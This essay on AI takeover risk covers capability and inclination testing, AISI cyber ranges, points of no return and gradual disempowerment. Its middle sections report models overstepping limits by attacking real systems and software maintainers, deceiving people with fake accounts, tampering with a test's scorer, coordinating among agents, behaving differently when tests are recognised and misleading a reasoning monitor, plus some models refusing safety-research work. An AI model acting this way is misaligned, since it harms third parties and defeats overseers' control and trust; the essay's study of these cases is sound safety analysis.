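Developers and government institutes test ability and inclination separately. An ability test sets a hard task, usually with the model's safeguards switched off, and measures how far the model gets. An inclination test gives the model a chance to do something it shouldn't and measures how often it does.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, uses the term *safety case* for a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A developer can argue that the system could not cause some harm, or that it would not. In November 2024, AISI published a template for "could not" arguments that explains how a developer might show that a model lacks the skills for cyberattacks.

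It is easier to argue that a system could not take over the world than that it would not, because its motives hardly matter if it fails at every task that a serious attack would require. But this argument goes out of date as models improve. According to AISI, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete in its narrow cyber tests has been doubling every few months. If a dangerous attack were eight times as long as the longest task a model could complete, and that length doubled every four months, the argument would hold for only three doublings, or one year.

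A model may also fail mainly because of how it was tested. AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed which tasks they could solve, so a developer also has to show that nobody could get the model to succeed by using more of it.

A model that is good at breaking into computers may also be good at escaping the sealed environment (a *sandbox*) it runs in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's warning that sandboxes and monitoring software could become less reliable for this reason. That would weaken a developer's argument that, even if its model has the skills, these safeguards would stop the model from using them.

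Safety then depends more and more on "it would not", which is harder to establish. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of cases. Its chance of getting through 100 tests without a slip is

0.97^100 ≈ 5%

so 100 clean tests cannot quite rule out a model that would misbehave 30,000 times in a million uses. Even this assumes that the tests resemble the uses. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of how it had tested its new model, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

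### What the models can do

In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first model it had placed at that level. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, a model meets the threshold if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out an entire attack on a difficult target given only a general goal.

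AISI measures similar skills on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range where the full attack takes 32 steps. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts.

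By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that it simulates a company network with a security design that specialists had reviewed and no way in left deliberately by its builders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

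The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the company's research computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

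A safety case based on Sol's failures would have been accurate for Sol but no use for the next model. Failed attacks can also mislead about the model that was tested. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but Astra later broke into Zero Energy every time. Both findings may be correct, since "hardened" covers a wide range and AISI had to switch off some of Windows' protections to run the simulation. Still, Irregular's tests did not justify concluding that Astra could not break into a well-secured network.

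Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways. Automated software protected the computers, but no security team was watching for intruders. The network was small and had no real users. A mistake in the router's settings let the models start further inside than AISI intended, though without any passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He still thought them serious enough for organisations to act on.

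Neither OpenAI's Critical rating nor Zero Energy measures the ability to take over the world. Sotala thought cyberwarfare was one of the abilities that might help an AI do this, and these models are clearly getting better at it. But the AI would also have to defeat or win over armed forces, survive the response of every government that noticed, and remain in control afterwards. These tests did not require the models to do any of this. Gaining administrative control of one company's computers, with no security team responding, might be an early step towards a takeover.

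A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) also depends on what everyone else has. On AISI's cyber tests, two *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If this continues, no model's owner will stay far ahead for long, and defenders will also be able to use the models' new skills to find flaws. But more people will be able to do serious damage, which makes a major strategic advantage (MSA) a more immediate concern than a DSA.

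### What the models did unasked

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside the exercise it was given. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real computers were involved. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It mainly looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install.

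Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

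By contrast, OpenAI says its own tests show that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions when browsing or doing office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, or about 6 in every 10,000, while Sol's raised 73. The two sets of results are compatible. A model can become better behaved in office work and worse in a hacking exercise where an illegitimate route leads to the goal, so no single rate describes how often Astra misbehaves.

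The largest incident happened in July 2026 during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a string of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

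Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They hardly needed an answer key, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the flag in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to tamper with the scorer, the target software or their own records, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

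The investigators also found that the agents could organise themselves. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the rest could learn from the result, and together the agents achieved things that none could have done alone. A group of AI systems can have a DSA only if its members can coordinate without being stopped, and these agents managed limited coordination for several days. Coordination was easy in this case, though, because they were all trying to get past the same scorer and had nothing to bargain over. METR says that its records were incomplete and that it had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of them.

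In the same month, agents went beyond the limits of AISI's own tests. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, as was then its normal practice. It found that agents had exceeded the limits in 10 of 122 runs. One of these runs used Sol. The other nine were among 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

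Anthropic had already found similar behaviour in its records. Its September 2026 analysis describes four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during exercises that a partner had accidentally left connected to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

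The rates vary so much from one setting to another that none of them describes a model by itself:

| Setting | Model | Runs that overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| Full simulation, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| Full simulation, September 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Test with real internet access, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
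| Test with real internet access, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| Replay from one point in a July run | Claude Mythos 5 | 83% |
| Replay from one point in a July run | Three other models | 0–13% |

The last two rows are from Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of the original runs but most of the replays, which began partway through a run that had already gone wrong. The replays are useful for comparing models, but they give little evidence of how often a model would get into that position.

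### Models that think they are in a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and the error can go either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 90 per cent of tests, and misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it does and 20 per cent when it doesn't. The measured rate is

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.9%

although in real use, if it always recognised that nobody was testing it, the rate would be 20 per cent. A model that treated simulated victims as fair game and left real ones alone would produce the opposite error.

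AISI names models' ability to recognize that they are being tested as the main limitation of its September results for Astra. This ability also affects comparisons between model generations. When Anthropic recreated the Python incident in a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 overstepped much less often than Mythos 5, and they did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested.

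Mythos 5's stated belief that its targets were simulated may not excuse its attacks. In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. By September, it had concluded that this explanation relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the Python incident without the rest of the context, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Making the situation look more real didn't meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

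AISI's investigation of the July case found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). The researchers repeatedly edited the summary of earlier events that they gave the model to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

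Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems especially right for a takeover, because an opportunity to seize control of the world would look far more like a test than a login page does. An AI could easily persuade itself that the opportunity was fake and take it anyway. Such reasoning can also mislead supervisors. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Python incident because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

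Pre-release tests have also missed serious problems. Anthropic says its checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the earlier Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only after the pre-release review, when Anthropic's staff were already using the model under monitoring.

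The largest gap in these tests is that takeover has never been a real option in any of them. Disguising the tests better would not fill this gap, because as long as the chance of success is practically zero, a model that would attempt a takeover at good odds behaves exactly like one that never would.

### A warning sign, or only a determined attempt at the task

Some researchers see the incidents as early signs of what more capable systems will do. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. On this reading, the worry is how small a reward can lead a system to break the rules. If a system will deceive a stranger just to pass a test, it gives little weight to honesty, and there is little reason to expect honesty to hold it back when it has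 much more to gain.

A reader of Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation: the system is trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful ways to do that. AISI explains its July incident similarly. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute thinks the behaviour arose because the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective. The programmer Willison was not at all surprised by the attacks on real targets, since AISI had given agents internet access and disabled their safeguards.

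Good evidence supports the task-driven explanation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as its four. In those four, no model pursued a goal beyond its exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight, and some models tried to stop. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four leading models the chance to sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with some of the work. An AI preparing to take over would have had a strong motive to sabotage such research.

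But the explanation is less comforting than it sounds, because in the usual argument, AI would seek power only as a means to other ends. Mythos 5's behavior was a very small example of this. It needed an email address to upload its package and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It sought these resources, which nobody had offered it, because they would help with the task. It also gave up on the phone number as soon as it found a free email service, as Gallow would expect of an agent that has no use for more resources than its goal requires.

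The incidents therefore mainly support the premise that AI systems lack the restraints that hold people back. Mythos 5 and many of the ExploitGym agents had information about the rules and other people's interests, and disregarded both for very little gain. The incidents give much less support to the premise that these systems have goals about how the world turns out. An agent would provide stronger evidence of such goals if it kept its stolen access after the exercise ended, collected more than it could use, or resisted attempts to shut it down. METR has called for investigations into, among other things, whether agents would have been willing to do worse in other circumstances, The Decoder reports.

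The distinction between recklessness about a task and ambition matters less as tasks get longer. If an agent had to run a company for ten years instead of finishing a ten-hour exercise, the two could lead to much the same behaviour.

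## What a point of no return is

The people who could prevent an AI from taking over the world may lose their chance years before it tries. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo calls this earlier moment the *point of no return* and defines it as the day when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk".

The idea came out of conversations about careers. Someone who expects a takeover in fifteen years might think they have plenty of time for a six-year doctorate in AI safety. But if nothing they do after the fifth year can affect the outcome, they will finish too late for the degree to help, even though the takeover will still be years away. Forecasters tend to date the arrival of powerful AI by obvious milestones, such as the release of a superhuman AGI or the first doubling of the world economy in four years. Kokotajlo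 thinks the point of no return could come years before either.

### Three ways to be too late

Kokotajlo describes three situations in which no AI rules anyone yet but it may already be too late to stop a takeover.

Suppose a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it cut off from the outside world, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have similar systems, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger, so they will release theirs. Only another unaligned AI will be able to oppose those systems, though the conquest itself might take years.

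In one scenario, the economy comes to depend on many weak, narrow AI systems, which start a slow takeoff. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. They also earn so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People then wish they had done more research, or built a political movement, while that opposition was weaker.

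AI persuasion tools could bring about a point of no return by ruining public judgement, even if AI is not yet very capable at anything else. In this scenario, powerful factions have better tools than the people worried about AI because they have more money and data. The factions' quarrels take up all the attention of governments and AI companies, so nobody in charge will take the risk from AI seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community of worried people might also break up, or become worse at working out what is true.

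The persuasion example is the most doubtful of the three. In Kokotajlo's example, it would be enough for a few ministries and companies to stop listening to warnings, and cheap propaganda might achieve that. It is harder to see why they could never start listening again. Politics was full of strife and confusion long before AI, and a tool that made it permanently worse would seem to need extraordinary power over people's minds.

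Kokotajlo credits the same idea to the philosopher Toby Ord, who proposes dating a catastrophe by "the time when you can do something about it" instead of the time when it happens. One of his examples is climate change, whose effects come long after their causes. Suppose emissions in this century make it certain that an ice sheet will melt over the next 500 years. Ord would date the catastrophe to this century, although coastal cities would flood much later.

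### Potential points of no return

By 2021, Kokotajlo preferred the idea of a point of no return to that of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he would now frame the matter in terms of *potential* points of no return.

A potential point of no return is one that people may reach but can still avoid. In the example of the contained system, it might be the day a second developer finishes its own system. If the developers agree a year earlier to stop, that day never comes. A DSA also creates a potential point of no return, because once an actor is able to take over the world, its actions determine whether it is too late for everyone else. If it attacks, their last chance to stop it came before it gained the advantage, but if it holds back until they catch up, they never passed a point of no return.

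To predict a DSA, a forecaster has to say how far ahead an actor must be and what would count as dominating the world. Predicting a point of no return avoids arguments about the word "domination", because the forecaster asks only whether some group can still change the outcome. It isn't easier, though, because the forecaster has to know what everyone else could do as well as what the leader can. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo suggested that researchers could list the skills that might bring about a point of no return if one faction, or AI systems in general, had enough of them, and then look for a way to measure each one.

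In a note added to *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo separates points of no return that AI causes from those with other causes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Forecasts of AI progress concern only the ones that AI causes, but a student choosing a career should consider both. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will make the student's work futile within ten years, and an independent 10 per cent chance that something else will. The chance that at least one of these happens is

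1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37%

The causes can also combine. A war might lead governments to abandon their limits on military AI, for example.

### Too late for whom

One reader complained that Kokotajlo's post treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it depends on what people are able to do. The reader compared it to catching a falling ball in a net. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. If the net can stop it only at speeds below 49 metres per second, it is too late after five seconds. If the net can stop it at twice that speed, it is too late after ten. The ball falls the same way in both cases, so nobody can work out the point of no return without knowing how strong the net is.

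Kokotajlo agreed and replied that his definition had always referred to a "we", a group of people who have some influence now and might lose it. But in his examples, whether the point of no return has passed depends heavily on which group is meant. Researchers who cannot convince other developers to keep their systems contained have passed it, but a government that could send police into those developers' data centres has not. If an economy depends on AI, elected governments may all be unwilling to slow AI down, but the heads of the five largest AI companies might still be able to do so by agreement.

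The answer also depends on which outcome people want to prevent. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Kokotajlo listed five dangers of superintelligence in order of priority: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with biological weapons. It can be too late to prevent one of these but not another. For instance, if a chief executive commanded perfectly obedient superintelligent systems, the rest of the country might have lost its chance to stop a seizure of power, even though nobody had lost control of the AI.

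As with a DSA, a plan should count only if people could find it, recognise it and carry it out in time. Otherwise, as another reader observed, it would never be too late, because somebody could always type out the program for a safe superintelligence by chance.

### One day or a decline

Suppose that a group's influence is the chance that its best efforts would prevent a takeover that would otherwise happen. In this invented example, its influence falls from 80 to 10 per cent over five years:

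| Year | Influence | Change since the year before (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | – |
| 1 | 74% | −6 |
| 2 | 48% | −26 |
| 3 | 35% | −13 |
| 4 | 18% | −17 |
| 5 | 10% | −8 |

The biggest fall comes in year 2, when the group also becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. By year 3 it has lost more than half of the influence it started with. If a chance below 20 per cent does not count as significant, the point of no return comes in year 4. Someone could also reasonably say that the group never reaches that point, since even a one-in-ten chance of preventing a takeover is worth a great deal of effort.

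Kokotajlo's wording supports more than one of these answers. His definition refers to losing the ability to reduce the risk *significantly*, which suggests a fixed threshold such as 20 per cent. Later in the post, he describes the date as when people have significantly less influence than they used to, which suggests a comparison with their influence at the start. He has since said he meant a comparison with the influence people have now. On that reading, the date depends on when they ask. A person who joins the group in year 3 begins with 35 per cent and doesn't lose half of that until year 5.

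The reader who had compared the problem to a falling ball thought that influence is usually lost gradually, so there is probably no identifiable point of no return. In this reader's view, people lost a little influence when OpenAI began work, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo had allowed that the loss might be gradual, and might have begun years ago, but only in a short paragraph at the end. The reader wanted gradual loss to be the main account and the single day to be a rough approximation of it. In September 2022 Kokotajlo published a post called *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR stands for "point of no return"), so he may have had doubts too.

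The group in the example can often make good decisions without choosing one year as the point of no return. Suppose it could finish a quick project in year 1, or a thorough one, three times as effective, in year 4. If a project's value is its effectiveness multiplied by the group's influence when it is ready, the quick project is worth 1 × 74 = 74 and the thorough one 3 × 18 = 54. If the group could finish the thorough project in year 3, it would be worth 3 × 35 = 105, making it the better choice. A single date summarises the situation well only if influence falls steeply, for example from 80 to 10 per cent in a month, because then hardly anyone would disagree about which year mattered.

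### Whether influence can recover

A loss of influence is a point of no return only if the group that lost it never regains it. Alfour distinguishes a *hard* point of no return from a *soft* one. At the hard point, AI systems become able to stop people from turning them off. At the soft point, people could still turn them off but no longer want to, because the economy, the armed forces or even their romantic lives depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point will quite likely come first and will be about as difficult to reverse.

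Users showed such attachment on a small scale when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in 2025. They liked the model so much that the company soon brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI could have refused, but a government would find it harder to turn off systems that ran its power stations and air defences.

One objection to the soft point is that political will comes and goes. A parliament that refuses to regulate AI this year may change its mind after an election or an accident. Alfour replies that the soft point would come only when no independent will to govern was left. This answers the objection but makes the soft point harder to reach. An ordinary political deadlock would not qualify, even if it lasted for years, and people living through one might not be able to tell it from the soft point.

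Probably nobody would recognise a point of no return when it happened. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, an AI company finds evidence that its best system is misaligned. In one of the two endings, the company keeps using the system, and humanity dies out a few years later. The decision to keep using it is a good candidate for the point of no return, but the people who made it would have seen it as one of many difficult decisions.

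Hindsight would not settle whether it was already too late in a certain year either, because that depends on whether anything people could have tried would have worked, and they can only see the results of what they did try. So people will have to act without knowing. Wrongly concluding that it is too late is the worse mistake, because they may give up and make it true, or gamble on something desperate. If they wrongly conclude that there is still time, they waste their efforts, but nothing else they did would have saved them.

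### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *first critical try* is a more definite event. In an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argues that developers must get alignment right the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. Scientists normally solve hard problems by failing many times. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but if they fail on that first try, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

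Yudkowsky adds a time limit. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. Even if all the powerful developers held back, they would only postpone the problem, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. He thinks that having only one try would put humanity in grave danger even without a deadline, as would a deadline even with unlimited tries, and that humanity faces both constraints.

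The first critical try is a potential point of no return, because nothing terrible need follow if the system turns out to be aligned. Kokotajlo's point can come earlier, since the try may be hopeless before anybody makes it. If a remedy takes L years and has to be ready by date T, people must start on it by

T − L

Suppose the first critical try will come in 2032. If alignment needs eight years of research, the research had to start by 2024. If a law to stop the project would take two years to pass and enforce, it becomes too late for that in 2030. If several remedies could work, it is too late only once the last of their deadlines has passed. If nobody can ever align a superintelligence or prevent others from building one, it was too late from the beginning. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested 1837 as the date, the year Charles Babbage described his plan for a programmable computer.

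Paul Christiano also expects people to face a critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky underrates what they can learn from earlier failures. Developers can practise on systems that fail without killing anyone, and capable systems could do part of the safety research. Other critics doubt that there will be a single decisive try. If AI improves gradually and many systems of similar ability can watch one another, the outcome may not depend on any single run of one system. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky could cite the 2026 attacks on real computers as evidence. Developers survived the attacks and learned from them, as Christiano would expect, but Anthropic had seen no warning of behaviour this severe in its earlier tests, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

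### Claims that time is running out

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors. He said that lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* presented the same words as a warning about how long humans have to control AI. That is a much stronger claim, because people outside Congress might still be able to act after Congress had missed its chance.

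Hinton told the lawmakers that predictions of superintelligence had come down from 30 or 50 years to a few, and he told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI. These are reasons to think T is close, but the deadline depends just as much on L. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in September 2030. If Congress needs a year to pass a law and the government needs two more to put it into effect, they must start by September 2027, which is about when Hinton's year runs out. If they could do all of it in six months, they could wait until March 2030.

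The deadline also depends on which law Congress passes. Mint mentions two proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until there are safety rules. Developers might be able to install a kill switch quickly, but it would work only until the AI could disable it. A ban would be effective only while a government could find everyone capable of breaking it. To justify the one-year figure, Hinton would have to show that some such measure would succeed if Congress adopted it now but would probably fail if Congress waited until 2028.

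Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from September 2026, calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. A person can favour a slower pace because it might cause fewer accidents, without believing in a point of no return. The proposal supports a claim about such a point only if the companies could coordinate now but not later. That might happen if their AI systems did so much of the research that no outsider, and perhaps no employee, could judge how fast it was going. Evidence of this would have to come mostly from inside the companies.

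*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and reveal everything about it except the weights. This adds ten years to T in the formula, so a remedy that takes eight years, which would have been too late for 2030, would be ready in time.

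*AI 2040* implies a later deadline than Hinton's. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that nothing in the scenario seriously changes the race until the United States makes a deal with China, after AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. If the scenario is right, governments could do little until then and still succeed. But Kokotajlo himself expects superintelligence before 2030, the median forecast of his co-author Thomas Larsen. If it came in 2028, the plan as written would begin too late. Kokotajlo also says he may have been wrong to leave serious domestic regulation out of the earlier years, since a deal with China would be easier if the United States had already begun to regulate at home.

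Plan A would work only if two rival governments could verify the slowdown and a deal were still politically possible after several more years of growth. The second condition is hard to meet. The plan's authors think that by 2028 AI companies might be the largest in the world and might spend more on data centres than the United States spends on its armed forces. This would bring the world closer to Kokotajlo's example of an economy too dependent on AI to slow it down.

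Forecasts of T also change a lot. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that, after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo pushed back his estimate of when AI would be able to write code by itself. In 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that he had moved it earlier, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, three months after its previous forecast. The project uses a demanding standard, under which an AI company would have to prefer losing all its human software engineers to giving up its AI ones. Since the forecast can shift by more than a year in three months, nobody can know that there is one year left rather than three.

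Some people reject these warnings because they think T is far away. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, lawmakers have much longer than a year to prevent a takeover, although they might still want to act sooner against hacking and other harms.

Others accept the danger but think that more options remain. Alfour believes that one large country could once have made it a priority to stop superintelligence, but that this is now practically inconceivable. A critic replied that China's leader might still decide to do so and threaten war, or that mass unemployment might bring a party hostile to AI to power. A reader of *AI 2040* wondered why the American government would not simply take over the AI companies, since it has the legal authority and the country once banned alcohol. None of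 these options is pleasant or sure to work, but a government that still has them has not passed a point of no return.

Influence can also grow as the danger becomes more obvious. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he was greatly encouraged when about a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and when OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agreed. Public alarm makes remedies possible that nobody would have considered a few years earlier, even as more capable AI closes off others, and nobody has measured which is happening faster.

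If September 2027 passes without new laws or a disaster, that will neither confirm nor refute Hinton's warning, because the takeover he fears could still be years away. A warning would be easier to check if it named something people can do today but won't be able to do by a certain date. One such prediction might be that engineers will no longer be able to shut down a company's AI systems without also shutting down hospitals.

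## Irreversible loss without dominance, and dominance without irreversible loss

People could permanently lose control of the future even if nobody ever had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Somebody could also have a DSA for a time without anyone else losing control permanently. Suppose that humanity passes a point of no return when people in general can no longer keep or recover a say over what happens. There are then four combinations:

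| | Point of no return not passed | Point of no return passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a DSA | The United States and the Soviet Union in 1985, each able to destroy the other | AI systems with many different owners run the economy, the police and the armies, and people can no longer take these functions back |
| Somebody has a DSA | A government could disarm all its rivals, but does nothing until they can defend themselves | A company uses its AI to seize the world and sets up a regime that nobody can remove |

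### Losing control to nobody in particular

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how people might lose control without anyone seizing it. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, an institution can neglect people without becoming weaker.

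Nobody has to intend this. A company that lets AI make its decisions may grow faster than one that waits for human managers, so the slower company has to do the same or lose its customers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kulveit and colleagues as expecting that people will lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions, that AI-generated content will change the culture and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and that AI will run an efficient bureaucracy with no place for democratic participation. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, voters who want to restrict automation may face a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies, and may learn about politics from media that AI produces.

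People might remain numerous and rich even if they were permanently disempowered, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two other conditions for it. People must have lost their practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the rules under which AI operates, and they must have no realistic way to regain it. Automation alone meets neither condition. If AI runs a country's railways but parliament can still put human dispatchers back in charge, the country hasn't lost control of its railways.

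Countries that depend on oil income are a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI, points out that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work, and so have less reason to look after their citizens. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. According to Amadori and colleagues, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse".

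*Position* overstates the evidence by claiming that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in politics. They better support the claim that people can lose influence, or never gain it, while living comfortably.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, which suggests that good institutions can survive this kind of wealth if they exist beforehand. This supports the advice in *Position* that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. But Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals, police its streets and defend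 its borders, and nobody knows whether a democracy would last if it didn't need its people for anything.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a similar decline, which he called "going out with a whimper", but he traced it to the way AI learns. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. For example, persuading Bob to vote for Alice is easier than helping him work out whether he should, and reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime. As AI gets better at reaching measurable goals, the measures stop matching what people care about. A police force might reduce complaints by hiding its failures and intimidating the people who complain. At first, people notice and correct such problems. Eventually, the system becomes so complicated that correcting it also takes AI, which again pursues whatever is easy to measure.

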